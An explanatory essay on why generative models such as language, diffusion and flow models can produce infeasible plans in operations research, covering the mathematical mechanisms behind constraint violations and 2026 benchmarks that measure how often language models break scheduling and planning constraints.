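# Why sampling-based generative models can fail in operational decisions, and what verified feasibility requires

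## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions about scarce resources, such as how many nurses should work a shift, which van should visit which address, or how much power each plant should feed into a grid. Practitioners usually state a problem formally and give it to a solver, a program that searches for the best decision that meets every stated condition. Organisations are starting to use generative models for some of this work. These models learn a probability distribution from data and produce outputs by sampling from it. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar kind.

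A plan sampled from a generative model can look sensible and still be impossible to carry out. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that such models can be fragile in operational work unless other mechanisms provide verifiable feasibility (proof that a plan breaks no limit), robustness to distribution shift (acceptable results when conditions differ from past data) and stress testing (trials under adverse conditions). The paper, accepted by *Production and Operations Management* in May 2026, is conceptual and reports no experiments, so its factual claims need support from other researchers' measurements.

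### Operational decisions and feasible plans

An operational decision has variables (the quantities someone must choose), an objective (the number to minimize or maximize) and constraints (the conditions the choice must satisfy). The feasible set consists of the choices that satisfy all the constraints.

Suppose a company must send exactly 100 units of a product to three warehouses. Warehouse 1 has room for 50 units, warehouse 2 for 40 and warehouse 3 for 30, and delivery costs 1, 2 and 3 per unit. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the quantities sent, the problem is:

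minimise x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃
subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 100, x₁ ≤ 50, x₂ ≤ 40, x₃ ≤ 30, all whole numbers, none negative.

The cheapest feasible plan, (50, 40, 10), fills the cheaper warehouses first and costs 50 + 80 + 30 = 160. Of the 5,151 ways to divide 100 whole units among the three warehouses, only 231 (about 4.5%) are feasible, because the rest exceed the capacity of at least one warehouse.

The plan (55, 40, 5) adds up to 100 and costs 150, which is 10 less than the best feasible plan, but it is infeasible because five units would arrive at a full warehouse. Anyone who compared plans on cost alone would still choose it. Infeasible plans often cost less than feasible ones because they violate the limit that raises the cost.

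A plan with one violation may have no value, because the people who receive it cannot execute it as written, whereas a reader can skip one weak sentence in a paragraph and still get most of its value. Fixing the violation can also require changes elsewhere in the plan. Here warehouse 2 is already full, so the five units can only go to warehouse 3, which is easy to see with three numbers. In a roster of several hundred shifts linked by rest rules and qualifications, moving one nurse can violate other conditions, and the repair can be as hard as the original problem.

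A soft constraint is a limit that can be exceeded at a penalty. For example, if the warehouse manager can stack five extra pallets in the aisle for a fee, the capacity is a soft constraint, and the fee belongs in the objective as a penalty. A hard constraint cannot be violated at all. Most of the dispute is about hard constraints.

### How the models produce an output

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each one, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling routine draws one at random according to those probabilities. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, and then the same prompt should give the same answer. In the allocation example, the model might write "50", then "40", then "10", or it might write "55", "40", "5". The sampling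 routine doesn't add up the numbers or compare them with the capacities. The model may write out the sum in its answer and correct itself, which helps, but that check is also generated text and can be wrong.

A diffusion model works on the whole output at once. During training, developers add random noise to real examples in small steps until no structure remains, and they train a network to reverse the process. To generate something new, the program starts from random noise and applies the network many times, usually adding a little fresh noise at each step. In the allocation example, the output is a point with three coordinates that moves towards the region where the training plans lie. It might end at (50.3, 39.8, 9.9). The total is right, but the first number exceeds its capacity and none is a whole number.

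A flow model also begins at a random point, but then follows a fixed rule, dX/dt = v(X, t). X is the current position, t is time along the path, and v is a velocity field, a learned function that gives the direction and speed of movement at each position and time. Because only the starting point is random, the same starting point and numerical settings always produce the same plan, and an auditor can replay the path that led to a bad one.

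Dai and colleagues favour flow models partly for that reason. They present these models as a design pattern and don't claim better performance. They also acknowledge that determinism doesn't guarantee safety, since it can spread a wrongly stated constraint faster, and that diffusion models have a deterministic version too. Even if less randomness makes auditing easier, it may not reduce the number of broken constraints.

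### The argument and the autonomy paradox

Dai and colleagues do not number their premises, but their case comes down to four:

1. **Training rewards plausibility.** Developers train most generative models to produce likely continuations of patterns in their data.
2. **Operations require feasibility.** A usable decision satisfies every hard constraint, stays stable when its effects feed back after a delay, and holds up when conditions change.
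3. **Errors concentrate in rare regimes.** Demand surges, several suppliers fail together, sensors degrade. Standard training favours typical cases and smooths such states away, yet they can account for most of the harm.
4. **Delegation multiplies the cost of errors.** A system that acts by itself acts fast and at scale, and each action changes what is possible next.

They conclude that a generative model needs formal structure around it before it can act, and that it needs more structure as people delegate more to it, because small errors and hidden violations then take effect directly. They call this the "autonomy paradox", since one might expect a more capable system to need fewer rules.

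The paper describes how the role of operations research changes across three degrees of delegation. When a person decides, operations research supplies a solver. When a model proposes actions and something else approves them, operations research supplies guardrails, such as checks against hard constraints and limits on risk. When an operation is fully autonomous, its practitioners set the rules for which actions are admissible, what triggers an alarm, and who or what takes over. Power grids have already moved some way in this direction. Operators used to calculate adjustments that people then carried out. As control becomes automatic, more of the effort goes into the reserve requirements and operating limits that every controller must meet.

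The premises differ in how much evidence they need. The premise that operations require feasibility is nearly a definition, and nobody disputes it. The premise about training fairly describes imitation, and Dai and colleagues limit it to that case, but developers also train recent reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program has checked. How far such rewards teach a model to respect new constraints is an empirical question. The premise about rare regimes combines two claims, that models err more often in unusual conditions and that errors there have worse consequences, and either could be true without the other.

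Delegation leads to more errors partly because an automated system can commit to many more plans than a planner would request. If a model breaks a constraint in one plan out of 1,000, a planner who requests one plan a day will see a bad one about every three years, and can discard it. A system that commits to 1,000 plans a day will break a constraint about once a day on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. They may not be independent, though, because a demand surge or a faulty sensor can spoil many plans at once.

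Dai and colleagues cite a real failure at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which recalled software in December 2025 because its vehicles could pass stopped school buses. The case shows how a regulator treats a rare breach of a hard rule. It is weaker evidence about sampling, since they do not trace the fault to a generative model.

The strength of their claim also varies. In the abstract, they say only that stochastic models "can be fragile" when they lack support. Later they write that operations demand guarantees that stochastic generation and after-the-fact checks cannot supply. Yet for partial automation they recommend "propose-then-certify", in which a learned model proposes a plan and an optimisation layer checks it against the hard constraints, repairing it where necessary. The evidence could support the weaker claim without proving the stronger one.

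### Structural and semantic constraints

Dai and colleagues also separate semantic constraints from structural ones. Semantic constraints govern the content of an output, such as its attributes, labels or the preferences it reflects. Structural constraints determine whether anyone can carry the action out. They cover capacity, conservation (what enters a warehouse must leave it or stay there), whole numbers and order in time. In the allocation example, the total of 100, the capacities and the whole units are structural, while a request to present the plan as a table with a polite covering note is semantic. A model can follow that request perfectly and still send 55 units to a warehouse with room for 50, so Dai and colleagues hold that semantic alignment alone cannot make a system safe to delegate to.

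Structural constraints also link one decision to the next. After 100 units have gone into storage, the three warehouses have room for 20 more. If nothing leaves overnight and another 100 units arrive in the morning, no feasible plan exists, however good the model. Dai and colleagues give the equations for a similar case, a factory that supplies a distribution centre. On any day the factory can ship at most its stock plus that day's production, so the amount it ships today affects how much it can ship tomorrow.

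The usual ways of steering a generative model are better suited to semantic constraints. Nothing enforces a prompt, and a model or optimiser may still break a constraint when doing so saves more than the penalty. Suppose the company charges itself 1.5 for each unit over capacity. The cheapest plan is then (60, 40, 0), which costs 140 for delivery plus 15 in penalties, a total of 155, against 160 for the best feasible plan. Any penalty above 2 per unit makes the best feasible plan the cheapest in this example, but someone has to work out that figure first, and a generative model trained with the right penalty will still only tend towards the feasible set.

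The line between semantic and structural constraints is not perfectly sharp. Dai and colleagues list fairness criteria as semantic, but also note that fairness requirements in hiring and credit increasingly take the form of mathematical constraints. A legal rule can be as strict as a physical limit. The difference is that nobody can execute an action as planned if it breaks a structural constraint, even if the law and the customer would tolerate it.

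### Two other positions

*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a moratorium on using generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon. Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, extends this position to every safety-critical system, meaning any that can directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. The moratorium would last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations (outputs that a model has wholly or partly fabricated) and developers have access to real-world test sites.

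She charts applications by how much their output varies for the same input and how likely a malfunction is to hurt people. Robot vacuum cleaners are at the harmless end, even when they move at random. Weapons are in the dangerous corner, with self-driving cars just below. By this definition, most stock allocation falls outside her ban, but dispatching power or assigning hospital beds could well fall inside it.

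Some of Cummings's evidence is dated. She cites a study in which GPT-4, released in 2023, planned successfully in roughly 12% of attempts without substantial human help, which is weak evidence about current systems. She also overstates her case when she writes that neural networks give a different output every time they run on the same input. The variation in a language model comes largely from the sampling step, which an operator can turn off. Her doubts about human supervision do not depend on either point. Operators who face a stream of false information under time pressure tend to accept whatever the system recommends, so a person in the loop may add little. She also concedes, as an objection to her own view, that developers of self-driving cars learned how common phantom braking was (a car stopping hard for an object that does not exist) only after they had put cars on the road.

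Dai and colleagues quote Cummings with approval, but they would surround the model with checks and limits where she would withhold it. Much of the difference depends on whether people can detect an error before they act on it. In the allocation example, one addition and three comparisons expose an infeasible plan, so nobody has to predict when the model will go wrong. No such test exists for Cummings's example of a drone that labels a truck as a tank. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), from a Geneva security-policy centre, takes a middle position. It argues that generative AI is highly unsuitable for weapons, but that the right response to AI in weapons is strict governance and testing rather than an outright ban.

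Others expect better models to close the gap, and recent results give this view some support. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) had language models play the MIT Beer Distribution Game, a classroom simulation in which each stage of a supply chain orders stock from the next and deliveries arrive late. Human players tend to overreact, so small changes in demand cause large swings further up the chain. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 outperformed both people and older models, cutting total costs by up to 67%.

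Simchi-Levi also co-wrote *Assured Autonomy*, and the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Long and colleagues say that success depended on guardrails, the data the agents shared and the prompts, as well as the choice of model. The game is also a lenient test of feasibility. In its standard form, a player may order any quantity and unmet demand becomes backlog, so a poor order costs money but is still feasible. The result is evidence that newer models manage costs better, but it does not measure how often they break hard constraints.

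Still, the expectation is reasonable, because people break constraints too, and a model that did so once in a million plans might need no more supervision than a careful planner gets. But someone would first have to show that the model's violation rate is that low. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than one in a million, a tester needs about three million consecutive plans without a violation, drawn from the conditions in which the model will be used, including the rare ones.

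## Why does a model trained on feasible plans produce infeasible ones?

If every plan in the training data satisfies every constraint, a model that learned the distribution of those plans exactly would never produce an infeasible one. Any infeasible plan a model samples therefore comes from a difference between the learned distribution and the real one. Several mechanisms produce such a difference, and some of them provably give infeasible plans a probability above zero. That probability may still be too small to matter, and usually we can only find out how large it is by measuring it.

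### What the training objective leaves out

Developers usually train a generative model by maximum likelihood or a related method, which means that they adjust it until it gives the training examples as much probability as possible. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = the average, over real plans x, of log(q(x) / p(x))

Here q is the distribution of real plans and p is the model's. The divergence is zero when the two match, and it grows when the model gives real plans too little probability. It does not include the warehouse capacities. *Constrained Generative Modeling with Manually Bridged Diffusion Models* (2025) adds such limits as a separate condition, minimising the divergence subject to all of the model's probability lying inside the permitted region. Ordinary training minimises the divergence without that condition.

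The objective still discourages infeasible plans indirectly, because any probability the model assigns to them is unavailable for real ones. If a model puts a share ε of its probability on infeasible plans, and all the real plans are feasible, the divergence is at least −log(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. A perfect fit would therefore rule out violations. But breaking a constraint in one plan out of 1,000 may add only 0.001 to the loss, which a developer could easily miss because the loss also covers every other detail of the plan. Diffusion models typically minimise a squared prediction error instead, which penalises an error of half a unit equally in either direction, although only an excess overfills a warehouse.

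The training data may also include infeasible plans. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If too few training examples are feasible, even a perfect copy of the data misses the required feasibility rate. This could happen at a company whose records hold plans as first written, before the warehouse staff corrected them. If enough examples are feasible, matching the data is optimal, but a trained model may still fall short because its network has limited capacity and learns from a limited sample. Deleting the infeasible examples before training fixes the data but doesn't remove these limits.

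### Why infeasible regions receive some probability

In the last step of a standard diffusion sampler, the network computes a point m(y) from the current position y, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The density of the output is then

p(x) = ∫ N(x; m(y), σ²I) r(y) dy

where r is the distribution of positions before the last step and N is the bell-shaped Gaussian density centred on m(y). A Gaussian density is above zero at every point, however far from its centre, and so is an average of Gaussian densities. Any infeasible region with positive volume therefore receives some probability, and further training can't change that.

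Many samplers leave out the noise in the last step, so this short proof doesn't apply to them. Flow models add no noise at any step, but a similar result usually holds for them. If the velocity field is smooth and doesn't grow too fast, each point in the space is reached from exactly one starting point. A Gaussian starting distribution then gives every region some probability, including infeasible ones. Dai and colleagues propose velocity fields whose paths never leave the feasible region, but this avoids the problem only if the starting points are also feasible.

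Neither argument gives the size of the probability. In the allocation example, suppose the quantity a model samples for warehouse 1 has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the mean is 44 units, the capacity of 50 is six standard deviations away, and the model exceeds it about once in a billion draws. If the mean is 50, the model exceeds the capacity in half of its draws.

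Good plans tend to be in the second position, like the best plan in the example, which fills two warehouses to the limit. If the errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, both capacities hold in only a quarter of draws, and with ten full warehouses, all ten hold in one draw out of 1,024. *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) reports this pattern in a two-variable problem, where the samples formed a roughly Gaussian cloud around the best solution that overlapped only slightly with the feasible region. The paper also covers linear programmes, which are problems like the allocation example without the whole-number rule. It proves that when a diffusion model is trained on their optimal solutions, the probability of a violation approaches one exponentially as the number of variables grows.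 A company could train on plans that leave spare capacity, but in the example each unit it moves from warehouse 1 to warehouse 3 adds 2 to the cost.

### Exact equalities

The requirement that the quantities add up to exactly 100 is harder for a continuous sampler to meet than any capacity limit. The points that satisfy it form a plane in three-dimensional space. A plane has no volume, so a model with an ordinary density over that space gives it probability zero.

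In practice, someone has to accept a tolerance. Suppose the sampled total is Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 2. It falls within 1 unit of 100 in about 38% of draws, within 0.1 in about 4% and within 0.01 in about 0.4%. Rounding to whole units doesn't guarantee a total of 100, because the model's three quantities might be 50.4, 39.4 and 10.2, which add up to 100 but round to 50, 39 and 10, which add up to 99.

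A model can violate the equality even when all its training data satisfies it. *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) points out that such data has no ordinary density in the full space, so quantities that diffusion training relies on can become undefined or grow without bound. The trained model tends to produce samples near the surface defined by the equality instead of exactly on it. In *Generative Learning of Densities on Manifolds* (2025), a model trained on 10,000 points from an S-shaped surface produced samples in a visibly thick layer on both sides of it.

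In *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025) altered four collections of photographs so that every image satisfied an exact condition on its overall brightness, then trained standard diffusion models on them. At least 99.9% of the generated images violated the condition. Variational autoencoders, which compress an example into a short code and rebuild it, violated a similar condition in about 29–38% of cases, but that test used rebuilt handwritten digits and was probably easier. These rates don't show how large the violations were. Imbalances of one watt and 500 megawatts both violate an exact power balance, but a grid operator can absorb only the first.

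Volume also matters when a problem has no equalities. Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints*, prove a simple bound:

feasibility rate ≤ K × μ

Here μ is the share of all possible outputs that are feasible, and K is the largest ratio between the probability the model gives a feasible output and the probability that output would have under uniform random choice. In the allocation example μ is 4.5%, so K must be at least 22 for 99% of the model's outputs to be feasible. Zhao and colleagues also studied tangrams, puzzles in which seven flat pieces must touch without overlapping. They estimate that each of the six contacts needed to connect the pieces removes one degree of freedom. At a tolerance of 0.01, the feasible share is then of the order of 0.01⁶, or 10⁻¹², and K must be around a trillion.

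A well-trained model might still meet the requirement set by the bound, but in the experiments the diffusion models mostly didn't. None of the tangrams from the plain model were valid, and strong guidance (extra steering towards layouts with fewer violations) raised the valid share to only 4.3%. In another experiment, the task was to pack rectangles into a region, with no requirement that the pieces touch. The plain diffusion model succeeded in 88.5% of cases when the pieces filled less than 30% of the region, but in 21% when they filled at least 70%. So diffusion models can respect hard constraints fairly often when there is room to spare, but busy warehouses and full rosters leave much less room.

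### The gap between two valid plans

Diffusion models can also produce something in between two valid plans, which is related to the score they learn. The score is the gradient of a distribution's log-density, s(x) = ∇ log p(x), and it points in the direction where the density rises fastest. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², it is (μ − x)/σ², which points back towards the mean and grows with distance. A diffusion model learns the score at every noise level and follows it from noise to a finished output. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains that the score exists only where the density is positive and smooth enough, which is one reason for adding noise to the data.

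Suppose a load must go whole to one of two depots, coded −1 and +1, so every training example is one of these two numbers. When the remaining noise has a small variance t, the exact score is close to (+1 − x)/t for positive x and (−1 − x)/t for negative x. Points to the right of zero therefore move to +1, and points to the left move to −1. At zero the score jumps from −1/t to +1/t, and the jump grows as the noise disappears. Neural networks tend to learn a smoother function, with a slope in place of the jump. The push near zero is then too weak, and a point that starts there may not reach either depot before sampling ends.

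Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) identified this failure in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* and named it mode interpolation, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three Gaussians with means 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the midpoint between two neighbouring means was ten standard deviations from either. No training example lay in the gaps between the peaks, but some of the 100 million samples they drew from the model did. The share of samples in the gaps fell when they used more training data, moved the peaks further apart or took more sampling steps. When they replaced the learned score with the exact one, these samples disappeared. This is good evidence that errors in the learned score caused them, at least in this small problem.

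They also trained a model on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its outputs repeated a shape. The rule "at most one of each" resembles an operational constraint.

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) works out the two-point case exactly. It replaces the jump with a straight line whose width depends on a number δ between 0 and 1, where a smaller δ means more smoothing. A point x that lies within 1 − δ of zero at the start of the final stage finishes at x/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.5, a point at 0.3 finishes at 0.6, between the depots, whereas the exact score would take it to 1. As a result, the whole interval between −1 and +1 receives positive density.

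Chen also gives a reason why networks smooth the score. Almost all the noisy training points lie close to −1 or +1, so an error in the gap adds little to the loss, and regularisation (a preference for simpler functions during training) favours the slope. He used a deterministic sampler, so the effect doesn't depend on fresh noise at each step. This weakens the idea that diffusion models are unreliable because their sampling path is random. Smoothing is also useful, since a model with the exact score of its training set can only reproduce the plans in that set.

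How often a model produces in-between samples depends on the problem. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, counted 250 in-between samples out of 100,000 in a one-dimensional test and 1,627 in a two-dimensional one. Sharpening the learned score reduced these counts to 28 and 365. On the shapes task, sharpening cut the share of pictures with a repeated shape from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. These changes roughly offset each other, so the share of good pictures stayed at about 92%.

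Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, varied the smoothness directly. Stronger regularisation and smaller training sets both made the learned score smoother, and both produced more samples in the gaps. They also prove that, at a distance d from the region where the data lie, the model's density is at least

C × exp(−Sd − Ld²/2)

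where C is the lowest density at the edge of that region, S limits the size of the score and L limits how fast it changes. A smoother score has a lower L, which raises this minimum. They conclude that a higher L should reduce invalid samples, but that doesn't follow from the proof alone, because lowering a minimum doesn't force the density itself to fall. Their experiments support the conclusion better, though in photographs of hands the error in the score accounted for less than half of the variation in invalid outputs (R² = 0.44).

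In the allocation example, this mechanism can break only the whole-number rule. If two plans both add up to 100 and stay within the capacities, so does their average. The mechanism is more likely to cause problems with either/or decisions, such as which depot to use, which of two jobs goes first, or whether to start a generator that can't run below a minimum output.

### One token at a time

Language models write in discrete tokens, so they can hit an exact total. They can also write an infeasible one. For each possible next token i, the network computes a number zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

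P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential function is always positive, so every token has some chance of being picked, and so does every finite string of tokens, including "55, 40, 5". Here too the chance can be negligible. The sampling routine will pick a token whose number is 20 below the highest less than once in 480 million draws. Operators can also truncate the distribution, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This sets the probability of the other tokens to zero, but it removes them because they are unlikely, whether or not they lead to a feasible plan. If the model wrongly gives "55" a higher probability than "50", truncation may remove "50".

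The larger difficulty is that a constraint can apply to the whole plan, while the model fixes the plan one piece at a time. Suppose it assigns 30 units to warehouse 1 and 35 to warehouse 2. Both quantities fit, but the remaining 35 units must go to warehouse 3, which has room for only 30. The second assignment made the plan infeasible, but no capacity was exceeded until the third.

A model with perfect next-token probabilities would avoid this, because "35" never follows "30" in feasible data. The format itself therefore doesn't prevent a model from producing feasible plans. But to get those probabilities right, the network must in effect determine whether each partial plan still has a feasible completion, which can be as hard as repairing a broken roster.

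Zhao and colleagues tested a model that placed rectangles one after another. A filter blocked immediate overlaps but did not check whether the remaining pieces could still fit. The model succeeded in 55.5% of the easy cases and 2% of the hard ones. Early placements that left no room for later pieces probably explain much of that drop, but some failures may have occurred because the model had to learn the region's boundaries from a text description.

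### Many constraints at once

The earlier calculation for 1,000 plans a day also applies to 1,000 constraints in a single plan. If the model satisfies each constraint with probability 0.999, independently of the others, about 37% of plans satisfy all 1,000. For 99% of plans to be completely right, the model could violate each constraint in only about one plan in 100,000.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the same error rates could leave anywhere from none to 99.9% of plans feasible. The average is one violation per plan in every case (1,000 × 0.001). No plan is feasible if each has exactly one violation, while 99.9% are feasible if the violations all occur together, in plans that break every constraint. Errors with a common cause, such as a misread demand figure, tend to occur together, so they make fewer plans infeasible. A planner is also more likely to notice a plan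 with hundreds of violations than one with a single violation.

Constraints that compete for the same resource instead make feasible plans rarer than independence would predict. Among the 5,151 ways to divide the 100 units, warehouse 1 stays within its capacity in 75%, warehouse 2 in 64% and warehouse 3 in 52%. If these events were independent, all three would hold in about 25% of plans. The true share is 4.5%, less than a fifth of that, because units kept out of one warehouse have to go to another.

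The exact probability that every constraint holds is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance that the first constraint holds, times the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. Zhao and colleagues describe rectangle packing this way. Each factor is the share of positions still open to the next rectangle after the earlier ones are placed, and the factors shrink as the region fills.

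Sudoku is an example of such linked constraints, since each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit once. Drozdova (2026), in *Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?*, trained small models on completed grids only. With one noise schedule, samplers based on the learned score produced a valid grid in about 12–13% of attempts, and a different diffusion sampler did better. If the 27 rules were independent, a model that met each one about 93% of the time would produce a valid grid in only about 13% of attempts. Success rates for single constraints can therefore be high even when most plans are infeasible, so a useful test must measure how many plans satisfy every constraint.

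## How often do current models break constraints?

In three benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) published in 2026, even the best language model broke at least one requirement in 35% to 65% of its plans. A program checked every plan against every requirement. The rates depend heavily on the type of problem, the wording and how much the model reasons before it answers, so no single figure describes current models.

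### One attempt, no tools

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, February 2026) tested six models on 200 business problems, 20 in each of ten areas of operations research. A language model wrote the problems, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, found a solution to each and proved that no better one exists. The tested models received each problem in plain English and had one attempt to return a complete plan, without a solver or any feedback. A checker then tested each plan against every constraint and recalculated its cost or profit.

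GPT-5.2-pro had the highest feasibility rate, 65.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 64.0%. The other four models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reached between 44.5% and 50.5%. With 200 problems, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the first two models are effectively tied. GPT-5.2-pro also had the highest share of plans that were both feasible and within 0.1% of the best possible result, but that share was only 30.5%.

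| Area | What the model decides | Feasible, average of six models | Feasible and within 0.1% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | Which sites to open, and whom each serves | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Production mix | How much of each product to make | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| Order fulfilment | Which source supplies each order | 79.2% | 10.8% |
| Job-shop scheduling | When each step runs, and on which machine | 76.7% | 34.2% |
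| Shift scheduling | Who works which shift | 70.8% | 42.5% |
| Portfolio | How much to invest in each asset | 66.7% | 10.0% |
| Vehicle routing | Which route each vehicle takes | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| Bin packing | Which item goes into which bin | 26.7% | 14.2% |
| Project planning | When each task starts and finishes | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Crew assignment | How many hours each worker spends on each task | 0.8% | 0.0% |

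In crew assignment, only one of 120 plans was feasible. The problems combine minimum hours for each task with required qualifications and limits on how unevenly work can be divided among the crew. These rules are easy to satisfy one at a time but hard to satisfy together. Results also varied widely between models, which can't be seen from the averages. In vehicle routing, GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 80% of the problems, while each of the two Claude models did so for 10%.

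Some failures may be partly due to unclear instructions. In project planning, all six models made tasks too short in nearly every problem. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models systematically misread how durations work, but a mistake shared by all six could also mean that the instructions were unclear, for example about whether a task that runs from period 3 to period 5 takes two periods or three. In bin packing, the most common violation was a reference to a bin that didn't exist, such as "b2-1", which could be a model's attempt to name the first bin of type b2. A company still couldn't use these plans, but better instructions might fix them. Without project planning, GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility rate would be about 72%. A single misunderstanding is less likely to explain the failures in crew assignment, where the checker found 38 types of violation.

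Tso and colleagues work for Haladir, which is developing similar problems as possible training material for models. The company therefore has a commercial reason to show that models need such training. The researchers say they will release the problems and the checker, which would let others repeat the test.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, August 2026) mostly uses larger problems. The benchmark contains 1,132 scheduling problems from established research collections, with an average of 30 constraints in the smallest type and 740 in the largest. Thirteen models again had one attempt at each problem and no tools. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9% of the problems, Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 29.5% and GPT-5.4 for 3.7%. The average across all thirteen models was 15.2%.

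GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for all 80 hard job-shop problems, but for only 4% of the 200 hard single-mode project scheduling problems. In job-shop scheduling, each job is a series of steps in a fixed order, and each machine can handle one step at a time. In single-mode project scheduling, some activities must wait for others to finish, and all of them share limited resources such as workers.

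Neither of these problems has a deadline in its standard form, so anyone can build a feasible schedule by running one activity at a time in a permitted order. The models also had to make their schedules finish as early as possible, and many of their violations probably came from trying to run activities in parallel. The low rate in project scheduling therefore means that the models often failed to produce a feasible schedule while also trying to save time, even though feasible schedules are easy to find.

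Claude Opus 4.6 produced feasible plans for 80% of the 20 job-shop problems in ConstraintBench and for none of the 262 in SCHEDBench. Problem size probably explains part of the gap, but the test conditions also differed. Tso and colleagues gave the models a large budget for reasoning before they answered. Sharma and Sharma used the default settings and told the models to write only the schedule, with no reasoning.

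### The same problem in different words

A reliable model should do equally well however a planner describes the problem. To test this, Sharma and Sharma used templates to write several versions of each of 470 of their problems. The plain version stated the constraints in their original order. Other versions shuffled the constraints, changed the setting (a factory job might become a film scene) or reworded the sentences, and a final version combined all three changes. The numbers, the feasible schedules and the best possible result stayed the same. Two annotators compared 100 of the problems with their sources and found no errors of meaning.

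With all three changes, the average feasibility rate fell from 26.1% to 21.5%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. Most of GPT-5.5's drop came from project scheduling.

| Type of problem (number) | GPT-5.5, plain | GPT-5.5, all changes | GPT-5.4, all changes | GPT-5.4 writing solver code, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop (100) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Multi-mode projects (100) | 89.0% | 53.0% | 1.0% | 42.0% |
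| Single-mode projects (100) | 82.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Nurse rosters, 7 days (80) | 100.0% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nurse rosters, 28 days (69) | 65.2% | 63.8% | 56.5% | 44.9% |
| University timetables (21) | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All (470) | 84.0% | 61.5% | 8.5% | 39.6% |

The 4% rate for hard single-mode projects comes from the version with all the changes, so it reflects the varied wording as well as scheduling difficulty.

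To find out which change mattered most, Sharma and Sharma counted the violations per scheduled item in each version. Any new version can shift this number slightly by chance, so they made several random variants of each change and measured how much the results varied between them. Shuffling the constraints had an effect larger than this variation in five of the thirteen models, including GPT-5.4. Rewording had an effect larger than the variation in only one model, and a new setting had none that large in any model.

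GPT-5.5 was not among the five, and the median effect of each of the three changes on it was zero, yet its feasibility fell 22 points when all three were combined. One possible reason is that a median stays at zero as long as more than half of the problems show no change, so it can miss a large effect on a minority of them. The three changes may also do more harm together than separately. Either way, a company that tests a model on one description of its problem could overestimate how well the model will do with another.

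In a smaller experiment, Sharma and Sharma asked nine models, not including GPT-5.5, to write a program that solves the problem, then ran the program and checked the schedule it produced. GPT-5.4's feasibility rate rose to 39.6%, from 8.5% when it answered directly, and its feasible job-shop schedules rose from 0 to 100 out of 100. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also improved. The other six models did worse than when they answered directly, with Qwen 3.5-27b falling from 34.7% to 14.6%. The average for the nine models barely changed, from about 16.5% to 17.4%. Writing code helps only if the code states the problem correctly and runs, and the weaker models often failed to write such code.

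### Plans that are almost right

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested models on 120 travel problems, each in Chinese and English, and scored both single requirements and whole plans. The models could use tools up to 400 times per problem to look up trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and opening hours, and then had to write a minute-by-minute itinerary with a budget.

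A program checked eight aspects of each itinerary, such as whether the times overlapped, whether the attractions were open and whether the costs added up. It also checked whether the itinerary met the traveller's own requests. Over four runs, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting passed 88.5% of the eight checks on average and met all of the traveller's requests in 83.3% of cases. But only 35.0% of its itineraries were correct in every respect, the best result of any model.

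These numbers fit together. If each aspect is right with probability 0.885, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct itinerary is

0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 0.31

The measured 35% is slightly higher, perhaps because errors tend to occur together.

Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel plans from Claude Opus 4.5. The most common problem was that parts of a plan didn't fit together, as with overlapping activities. Plans also often broke limits that the traveller hadn't mentioned and the model had to discover, as when it booked four people on a flight with only two seats left. Sometimes the model found the right information but copied it wrongly, for example writing a price of 100 yuan as 150.

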